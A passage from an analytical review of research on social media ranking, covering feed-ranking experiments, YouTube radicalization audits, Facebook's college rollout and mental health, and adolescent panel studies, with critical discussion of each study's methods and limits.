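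Over the eight weeks, engagement ranking changed how participants saw their network, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. The company's behavioural data would therefore have shown little sign of the effect.

After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, and they saw less toxic content. Kellogg Insight says the third feed reduced the influence of extreme users without judging content, while Northwestern says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If Northwestern is right, some of the reduction in toxic content was built into the feed and is less surprising. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might not hold on a platform with more political variety.

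### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, tested five ranking algorithms on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Expert judges helped to choose three of the algorithms from a competition to design healthier rankings, and the organizers added two of their own. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X whenever they used those sites on a computer, while a control group of 2,729 people kept the normal ranking.

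| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No clear change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change |
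| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates showed less polarization, with an average effect of 0.027 SD, but the experiment was too small to show which ranker worked best. The difference between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own party.

Stray and colleagues compare this effect with the long-run rise in polarization, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the rankers reversed two and a half years of that rise. The conversion to years depends heavily on the measure. By Cunningham's figure of 1.1 SD in 40 years, an effect of 0.027 SD equals about one year of the rise.

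People also spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why. The increase on X is evidence that its existing ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there. Facebook would have lost a little use, so the results don't remove its incentive to keep its existing ranking.

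Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). Perhaps reading more news is unpleasant, or the inserted posts displaced ones that people valued. The team also hadn't tested the rankers on users and improved them first, as a company would. Add News had the largest estimated benefit for polarization, but it also worsened reported experience the most, so a platform that judged it by user satisfaction would probably have dropped it.

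The evidence for worse experiences is significant at the 1% level, which makes it statistically stronger than the evidence for less polarization, which is significant only at the 5% level. Polarization was also one of ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten reached the 5% level. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes the fall in polarization more believable. The agreement among the five rankers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five were compared with the same control group.

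Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The experiment also tracked attitudes for less than its full six months. The last survey took place in the week before the inauguration on January 20, a little over four months after the experiment began, and three of the rankings had started late because of technical delays. Only 3,739 people answered that survey. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups, and they think the effects had probably levelled off, since users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish responding to ads, and nobody has shown that political attitudes settle faster.

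### Wellbeing with and without the ranking

Few of these experiments help show whether engagement ranking explains why people feel slightly better after leaving Facebook. The X experiment is the most informative. Gauthier and colleagues' figures imply that switching to the chronological feed improved wellbeing by at most about 0.03 SD, compared with 0.06 SD for leaving Facebook in 2020. This suggests that changing the feed for seven weeks does less good than leaving the platform. The comparison is loose because the platforms were different and the X survey measured satisfaction with life, which may change more slowly than mood.

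The estimate for switching the algorithm on is less precise. It is consistent with anything from a slight improvement in wellbeing to a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations, so X's ranking could have made people newly switched to the ranked feed noticeably less satisfied without the experiment detecting it.

### Why the effects might be larger than they look

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a platform. If a company changed everyone's feed, each user's friends would change too. Less polarized people tend to share less polarizing material, so their friends might become less polarized in turn. If the feedback works in the same way each time around, then

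total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the further change that people cause in one another for each unit of change in their attitudes. If r is 0.5, the total is twice what an experiment on separate individuals would find. For the total to be ten times as large, r would have to be 0.9, which means that people's attitudes would depend almost entirely on one another's posts. None of these experiments measured r.

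Ranking might also change what people choose to post, an effect that Milli and colleagues point out Meta's experiment couldn't measure. A politician gains nothing by writing for the few thousand people in an experiment, but might write more conciliatory posts if every feed ranked them higher.

Experiments that rely on browser extensions also miss phones, where most social media use takes place. If participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did a quarter of their scrolling on a computer, the new rankers changed only that quarter. This was less of a problem for Piccardi and colleagues, who told participants to use X only on the web.

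Finally, most participants had used ranked feeds for years. The X experiment suggests that a few weeks without a ranked feed may not reverse the effects of those years of use.

Cunningham, who used to work on content policy at Facebook and Twitter, tried to adjust the Meta results for such omissions. He also considered how small and brief the changes were, and that Facebook had reduced partisan content before the experiments began. He guesses that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times as large as what the experiments measured, and concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in American polarization. But even his higher estimate would explain only a little over half of the 1.1 SD rise, since twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD.

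### Why they might not be

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Other countries with social media haven't seen a similar increase.

The experiments may also exaggerate the effect on an ordinary user. Piccardi and colleagues excluded the quarter of people whose feeds contained little politics, and Gauthier and colleagues recruited only active users, who they think respond more strongly than occasional ones. Four of the five projects took place during an American election campaign, when people saw a lot of political content. Participants in the X experiment also knew which feed they had, which may have affected their answers.

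Creators could adapt to a new ranking in ways that weaken its effect. If feeds rewarded posts that sound compassionate, some people would learn to fake compassion, as YouTube uploaders learned to write misleading titles. Users could also leave. Malhotra notes that when a feed becomes less engaging, people may watch cable television or visit other sites, which can be just as polarizing.

A company could settle some of these questions by changing the ranking for whole groups of friends, so that people who influence one another get the same kind of feed. It could also assign new accounts to a ranked or chronological feed from their first day, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow, and compare them a year later. Outside researchers would find either experiment very difficult, because a browser extension reaches only people who agree to install it.

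## Audits of whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme content

Outside researchers can't easily change how YouTube ranks videos, but they can record what it recommends and what people watch. Many audits use these records to test the claim that ranking for watch time draws viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a process critics call a "rabbit hole".

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularized the claim that YouTube leads viewers to extreme content in her New York Times essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018). She had been watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article when YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) quotes her comparison of YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food as its customers' tastes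 adjust. In VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*, the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot said the site recommended conspiracy videos because of its focus on watch time. *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) notes that Tufekci's exercise was unscientific, but a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

For the claim to be true, YouTube must recommend videos more extreme than the ones people are already watching, people must watch them, and watching must change their tastes or opinions. An audit of recommendations can't detect a change in tastes or opinions.

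### Commenters who moved toward the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) used 72 million comments to follow commenters across 349 channels. It compared media channels with three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the alt-right promotes them openly.

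The researchers tracked people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017. About 12% of those they could still track in 2018 had commented on an alt-right video, compared with at most about 5% of people who had started on media channels. Roughly 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder groups. The comments were rarely hostile; only five of the 900 that the researchers checked criticized the video.

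People moved toward the alt-right, but their comments don't show why. Members of these groups often appeared on one another's shows, and a viewer might have followed a guest to that guest's own channel.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a viewer who clicked on recommendations at random, using recommendations collected from May to July 2019. The viewer started from an alt-lite channel and, after following five channel recommendations, came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation ignored the three quarters or more of those recommendations that led to channels outside the dataset. The recommendations weren't personalized, and the researchers declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

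### What people watched and what YouTube showed them

Browsing panels record what volunteers do online. Data from one panel of more than 300,000 Americans, covering 2016 through 2019, showed that the far-right audience on YouTube was small and stable. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarizes such panels as showing that, on average, people didn't watch more radical content over time or as a session went on, and that those who watched it tended to read similar material elsewhere.

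Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record both what people browsed and what YouTube recommended to them. A browsing log alone doesn't include the recommendations people ignored. They followed 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. About 15% watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel (roughly, "anti-woke" commentary), and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel.

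Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

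Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. But if that rate held for all of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, about 2.5 million people would do so in under five months.

The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had earlier subscribed to such a channel after YouTube led them to it, so Chen and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. In the X experiment, the ranked feed had a similar lasting influence, because people kept following activists it had introduced.

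### Automated accounts

Researchers can test recommendations on many more accounts by using "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as viewers. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) trained 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 videos.

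YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the accounts' training. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. But the recommendations hardly became more extreme along the way. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones.

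The share of recommendations that led to channels earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel. Small chances add up over many steps, so a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance of at least one encounter. The list was broad, covering QAnon and white identity channels but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so an encounter could be with something fairly mild.

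Auditors disagree on which way YouTube leans. Haroon and colleagues found a bias to the right, whereas Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) used six invented political personas and reported the opposite in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

### Bots that copy real viewers

*Systematic review* covers 23 studies of YouTube up to 2021. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two cleared it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that audits of this kind don't compare the recommendations with what a viewer would have watched without them. A bot may receive partisan recommendations, but the viewer it imitates might have watched something more partisan on their own.

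Their "counterfactual bots" supply one. The researchers took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined

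viewer's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

On their scale, zero is the centre and anything above 0.16 is far right. If a person's last 60 videos average 0.18 and the top-of-sidebar bot's average 0.09, a researcher running an ordinary audit would record only the bot's 0.09 and conclude that YouTube pushes this viewer to the right. Comparing the two averages shows that the recommendations were half as partisan as the videos the person chose.

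The study's estimates imply a gap of about this size for someone whose first 60 videos included 20 from the far right and no other news. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news, and it didn't widen or narrow noticeably over the 60 videos. Ribeiro, who also worked on this study, concluded that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

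The study is strong evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations doesn't radicalize people, but its definition of preference favors YouTube because the real viewers had been using recommendations too. Someone who always picks the most extreme of 30 sidebar videos is making a choice, but YouTube put that video there, and a bot choosing at random would usually pick a different one. The experiment can't show what this person would have watched if YouTube had no recommendations.

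Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has lost interest in them. After watching 30 far-right videos, the bots switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the moderate ones, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage changed more slowly when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to a person watching at a normal pace.

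### Changing the recommendations for real people

Audits that use bots can't measure whether recommendations change people's opinions. To measure this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for the four experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose four more videos, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. A random half of them got sets in which three videos agreed with the one they had just seen, while the rest got sets in which two agreed and two disagreed.

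The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

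These three experiments were a weaker test than the number of participants suggests. Slanted recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that matched viewers' politics by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. A difference that small would probably not have changed many minds.

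The fourth experiment assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose what to watch. The videos in a sequence either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This escalation had no detectable effect on opinions, although moderates did shift according to whether their videos were liberal or conservative, so opinions could change within a session.

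Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. A shift of 0.005 per session would be too small for these experiments to detect. Over 40 sessions, such shifts would add up to 0.2, a large change, if they lasted, but the total would stay near zero if each faded before the next session. Researchers can't tell which would happen from a single session.

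Liu and colleagues say they also can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group or on other topics. For ethical reasons, they avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, two of the subjects that worried Tufekci. People may also be easier to persuade on topics they have never thought about than on gun control.

### YouTube's 2019 changes

After the criticism, YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Chen and colleagues report the company's claims that watch time from recommendations fell by 50% for such content and by 70% for channels people didn't subscribe to. Nobody had independently checked either figure against people's viewing.

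The bot studies, Chen's panel and Liu's experiments all came after these changes. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. But nobody can rebuild the 2018 recommender, and even Ribeiro's snapshot dates from the year of the changes. The best evidence about the earlier period is the panel that began in 2016, which counts against a general drift toward the far right but can't show what YouTube was recommending.

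If YouTube's figures are right, its ranking had been giving borderline videos a lot of exposure. The company could identify these videos from their content, without waiting to see how they affected viewers. That part of the problem fits the proxy explanation, because ranking by watch time rewarded borderline videos for holding attention regardless of their content.

Little evidence supports the claim that YouTube has led ordinary viewers step by step to more extreme content since 2019. The claim remains unproven for earlier years, for which there is much less evidence either way.

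### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

TikTok and YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, choose each video for the viewer, so results from YouTube's sidebar may not apply to them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 automated accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25. Passively watching partisan videos wasn't enough to make TikTok's recommendations meaningfully political, so the researchers had the accounts search too.

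*Normalizing toxicity* found a much faster change, using accounts based on four profiles of young people. After five days, misogynistic content on their "For You" pages had risen from 13% to 56%. It kept rising for the profiles built around loneliness and radical views, while softer material began to replace overt misogyny for the other two. The accounts in these two studies behaved differently and looked for different content, which could explain the difference in results. Neither study compared the recommendations with what a real person would have chosen. TikTok audits can also be hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly, according to earlier work cited in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026).

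*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) found that video topics drifted along chains of recommendations, and that political topics behaved differently from general ones. Drift needn't mean radicalization, since a chain that moves from a border dispute to entertainment has also drifted. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) cites research which found that Shorts favoured viral and emotional videos over political and educational ones.

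### People who already watch extreme videos

The claim that YouTube leads viewers to extreme content has more support for a small group of viewers. In Chen and colleagues' panel, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. About 54% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos were for other extremist or alternative videos, as were 74% of the recommendations people followed from those videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and other ordinary videos.

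This is compatible with the result from the counterfactual bots. YouTube gives these viewers far more extreme recommendations than it gives other people, but the viewers choose videos that are more extreme still. Recommendations make it easier for them to keep watching extreme videos, even if recommendations didn't lead them to start. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came directly from pages outside YouTube, including other social media.

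It is less clear how these people came to want such videos. Hostility toward women, measured in a 2018 survey, strongly predicted who would watch them in 2020. For alternative channels, the predicted viewing time rose from less than a minute a week at the lowest level of hostility to more than six hours at the highest, though with a very wide margin of error. The hostility came before the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded, but by late 2018 many of these people could already have been receiving YouTube's recommendations for years. The researchers acknowledge that those recommendations may have helped form the hostility in some cases.

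## Natural experiments and studies that follow people for years

The YouTube panel recorded people for only a few months. To study effects that build up over years, researchers can use a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives one group access to a platform before another. They can also run a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, usually once a year. Both designs cover enough time to study the most serious alleged harms, such as depression in teenagers. Their weakness is that nobody randomly assigns people to use or avoid a platform.

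### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in batches until September 2006, when anyone could join. Before then, students needed an email address from a college that had been admitted. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges ran twice a year between 2000 and 2008. Students joined quickly, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates.

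The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same)

Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at a college that doesn't have it yet. The method subtracts the second increase from the first and attributes the remaining 2 percentage points to Facebook. This removes lasting differences between the colleges and the effects of anything that affects all students equally, such as a recession.

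Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to 2 more students in every 100 having depression, and to 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

The estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined, so it includes the effects students have on one another, most of which deactivation experiments miss. Yet the effect on severe depression, 0.07 SD, was no larger than the 0.09 SD that the 2018 deactivation experiment found for a similar question. This suggests that most of the harm came from students' own Facebook use, though the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

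### How the effect grew

By early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester with access to Facebook, and a senior more than three. Braghieri and colleagues used such differences to compare students at the same college who answered the same survey. This comparison assumes that the usual gap between first-years and seniors would have stayed the same without Facebook, but it doesn't require different colleges to have followed the same trend.

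Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. Five semesters of access raised the chance of a recent depression diagnosis by about 32%, of being in therapy for depression by 50%, and of taking antidepressants by 33%. These are relative increases in fairly uncommon outcomes.

This is some of the best evidence for the delay explanation. Almost three quarters of users were logging in every day by early 2006, so Facebook's engagement and retention looked excellent. A short test would have understated the harm even if it had asked about depression. The effect could also have grown because more students joined over time, but the researchers think this is less likely because nearly everyone joined early. Their data stop at two and a half years of exposure, so they can't show whether people later adapt.

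### Harvard and the community colleges

Facebook started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last, so the order was not random. Dean Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, argues in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that the study relies heavily on comparing these two groups. Students at the first colleges had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, and the difference was about as large as the effect the study attributes to Facebook.

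Difference-in-differences removes an existing gap between colleges only if that gap would have stayed constant without Facebook. Suppose 30% of students at elite universities and 20% at community colleges have depression, and some new pressure raises both rates by a fifth, to 36% and 24%. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, so the method gives an estimated effect of 2 points, the size of the study's main result, even though Facebook had no effect.

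Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles that the first group had the longest exposure and more students at high risk, so leaving it out could make the average effect look too small. They also found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest divergence. Comparing students within a college avoids this problem and gives a consistent answer, which makes the result more believable than the main comparison alone would.

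### A social network without a ranked feed

When students joined Facebook in 2004 and 2005, it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed to rank. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after nearly all the colleges had access. The main comparison therefore can't provide evidence that engagement ranking harms anyone. If the result is right, a social network can worsen mental health without engagement ranking.

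The study's evidence points to unfavourable comparisons with other students. Effects were larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and Facebook changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. The researchers found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible. A ranked feed might intensify such comparisons by promoting the most admired photos, or weaken them by replacing classmates with strangers. Some students with the longest exposure answered after the News Feed began, so the feed could have contributed to the growth over time.

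### Panels that separate people from their circumstances

A panel can start with children who barely use social media and follow them as they take it up. The difficulty is that teenagers who use it heavily may differ from the others in ways that also affect their mood, such as having parents who argue. Many researchers now deal with this by splitting each answer into the child's usual level and that year's departure from it. They then estimate

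departure in symptoms next year = a × departure in symptoms this year + b × departure in use this year

A positive b means that when children use social media more than they usually do, they tend to have more symptoms than usual afterward. A matching equation tests whether symptoms predict later use.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to 11,876 American children, starting at age 9 or 10. The children reported their daily time on social media, which rose from an average of 7 minutes to 73 over three years, and their caregivers reported the children's depressive symptoms.

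| Interval | Use predicting later symptoms | Symptoms predicting later use |
|---|---|---|
| Start to year 1 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The numbers are in standard deviations (SD) of each child's departures from their usual level. In the last interval, a child whose social media use was one SD above their usual level tended to have symptoms 0.09 SD above their usual level a year later. Children who consistently used social media more than others did not consistently have more symptoms.

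The model controls for fixed differences between children but not for changes in their lives. A boy who moves to a new school may lose his friends, spend more time online and become depressed the following year, and his case would make social media look more harmful in the results.

*How Do Social Media Use, Gaming Frequency, and Internalising Symptoms* applied the same kind of model to a larger English panel, using three annual surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester who were 12 or 13 at the start. Time on social media didn't predict later symptoms of anxiety and depression in girls or boys, and separating active posting from passive browsing made no difference. In their own account, PsyPost's *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause*, the researchers reject a simple cause-and-effect explanation. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian panel from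 2013 to 2015 that also found no link in either direction.

### Heavy and light users

Other panels compare heavy users with light users and adjust for known differences between the two groups. This comes closer to the question parents ask, but differences that nobody measured are more likely to distort the results.

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 children in Melbourne every year from age 9 to 19. The analysis adjusted for the previous year's symptoms, social media use, bullying, sleep and parental support. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with about 6 more adolescents in every 100 having high depressive symptoms a year later (plausible range 3 to 10). Using it for one to two hours made little difference to depressive symptoms. The reported risks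 imply rates of roughly 28% with more than two hours of use and 22% with less than one, a difference of about 0.2 SD if symptoms follow a bell curve.

Effects were largest at ages 12 and 13, especially for girls, among whom the gap was about 11 per 100 (range 3 to 19). Results for anxiety were inconclusive, and self-harm showed no clear pattern. Nearly four in five participants had some data missing, which the researchers filled in statistically.

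*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among London pupils over two years. Those who used social networks for more than three hours a day at 11 or 12 had 1.7 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, compared with those who used them for up to half an hour. If 13% of the light users had such symptoms, about 20% of the heavy users would. Lighter use was not clearly linked to more severe symptoms.

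Short sleep and trouble falling asleep accounted for 11% to 33% of the associations between social media use and depression and anxiety. But the researchers measured sleep and social media use at the same time, so it is unclear whether late scrolling keeps children awake or children who can't sleep reach for their phones.

### Compulsive use and hours

Some panel studies measure compulsive use separately from time spent. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 children from the same American project that Nagata and colleagues used. The children answered questions about craving and loss of control in three successive years.

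Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time* reports that children whose addictive use of social media increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose addictive use stayed low. Children whose addictive use peaked at a high level had 2.39 times the risk. About 40% of the children fell into one of these two groups, and about 5% of all participants showed suicidal behaviour in the fourth year. These figures imply rates of roughly 3% with low addictive use and 7% with high or increasing use. Google was among the funders.

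Total screen time wasn't associated with any of the outcomes, and the researchers conclude that policy should target addictive use instead of hours. But they took total screen time from the start of the study, when the children were about 10, and measured addictive use up to the year in which they recorded suicidal behaviour. The more recent measure had a better chance of predicting that behaviour. Some of the addictive-use questions also touch on distress directly, such as whether a child plays video games to forget problems. A child who is already suicidal might agree for that reason.

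Panel studies have found mixed results on whether problematic social media use precedes poor mental health or follows it. A Dutch study, also cited by Nagata and colleagues, found that problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later, but not the reverse. How often pupils used social media did not predict their mental health. *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (Remondi, La Tona and colleagues, 2026) found that problematic use and emotional symptoms influenced each other.

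If loss of control matters more than time, that favours the proxy explanation, because companies record time.

### What the reviews conclude

In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. The committee concluded that existing research hadn't shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, but it recognized potential harms and benefits for individuals.

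*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, pooled 153 studies, all of which followed children over time. It found a correlation of 0.09 between social media use and later depression. If both measures follow bell curves, about 53% of children who used social media more than average would later have above-average depression symptoms, compared with 47% of those who used it less than average. The correlation with later problematic internet use was larger, at 0.21.

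Only about a fifth of the results in the review accounted for how children were doing at the start. In the others, the correlation could exist because some children were already depressed when they reported their use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) thought even these weak results were probably overestimates because of flaws in the method.

The link with depression was strongest in studies lasting up to a year (0.12) and weaker over one to three years (0.04) or longer (0.03). A child's use at 11 is a poor guide to their use at 15, so a long gap between surveys doesn't imply long exposure. The weaker links over longer periods therefore don't rule out the delay explanation, which predicts that harm builds up. The Facebook study measured length of exposure and found that the effect grew with it. For substance use, Teague and colleagues found the strongest link over the longest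 periods, though few studies contributed to these comparisons.

The review also makes it harder to attribute the Manchester result to the pupils' ages. It found a stronger link with depression at ages 12 to 15, almost exactly the Manchester age range, than in younger children.

### The dispute over youth mental health

Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, credits the psychologist Jean Twenge with first raising the alarm, in 2017, about the decline in teenagers' mental health that he blames largely on social media. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* sets out a version of his argument in which social pressure and addictive design draw some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use. On this account, heavy use raises their risk of depression through several routes, including comparison with others and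 the spread of emotions between friends.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, proposed that teenagers' troubles mostly affect how they use social media, or how much, rather than the reverse. The American panel doesn't support this, since symptoms there predicted no change in later use, but the Manchester panel doesn't support Haidt's view. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) object more broadly to overconfident claims of harm in popular books, on Netflix and on Substack, where Haidt publishes.

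The two camps disagree less about the average association than about what it means. Sceptics cite the figure that digital technology accounts for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescent wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The best-known source for this figure is an earlier analysis by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, and *Connected but at Risk* repeats it. Teague and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 corresponds to 0.8% of the variation. Haidt and Rausch reply that averages hide larger effects on girls, and they dispute that the effects are small.

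In 2021, 42% of American adolescents reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, up from about 28% ten years earlier. If half of all teenagers had moved from under an hour of social media a day to over two, and the whole Melbourne difference of 6 per 100 was causal, the rate would have risen by about 3 points, less than a quarter of the actual increase. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, if its effect stayed the same and didn't accumulate. Their own results on length of exposure cast doubt on the assumption that it didn't accumulate. Both calculations are rough, but they are compatible with social media being an important cause of the decline in young people's mental health without being the main one.

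The share could be larger if widespread use also harms teenagers who stay away. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that trials in which people quit alone can't detect such harm. Friends may still show their posts to someone who quits or pass on their low mood, and schools and clubs may organize everything online. Felton, who thanks Haidt for comments but doesn't endorse the whole hypothesis, recommends experiments that assign whole groups, such as schools, to use less social media. Orben is helping to lead a trial of reduced use in Bradford, England. The same evidence is also being argued over in court.

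### Australia's age limit

Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. If the law worked, researchers could compare teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, and see what happens when friends leave the platforms together.

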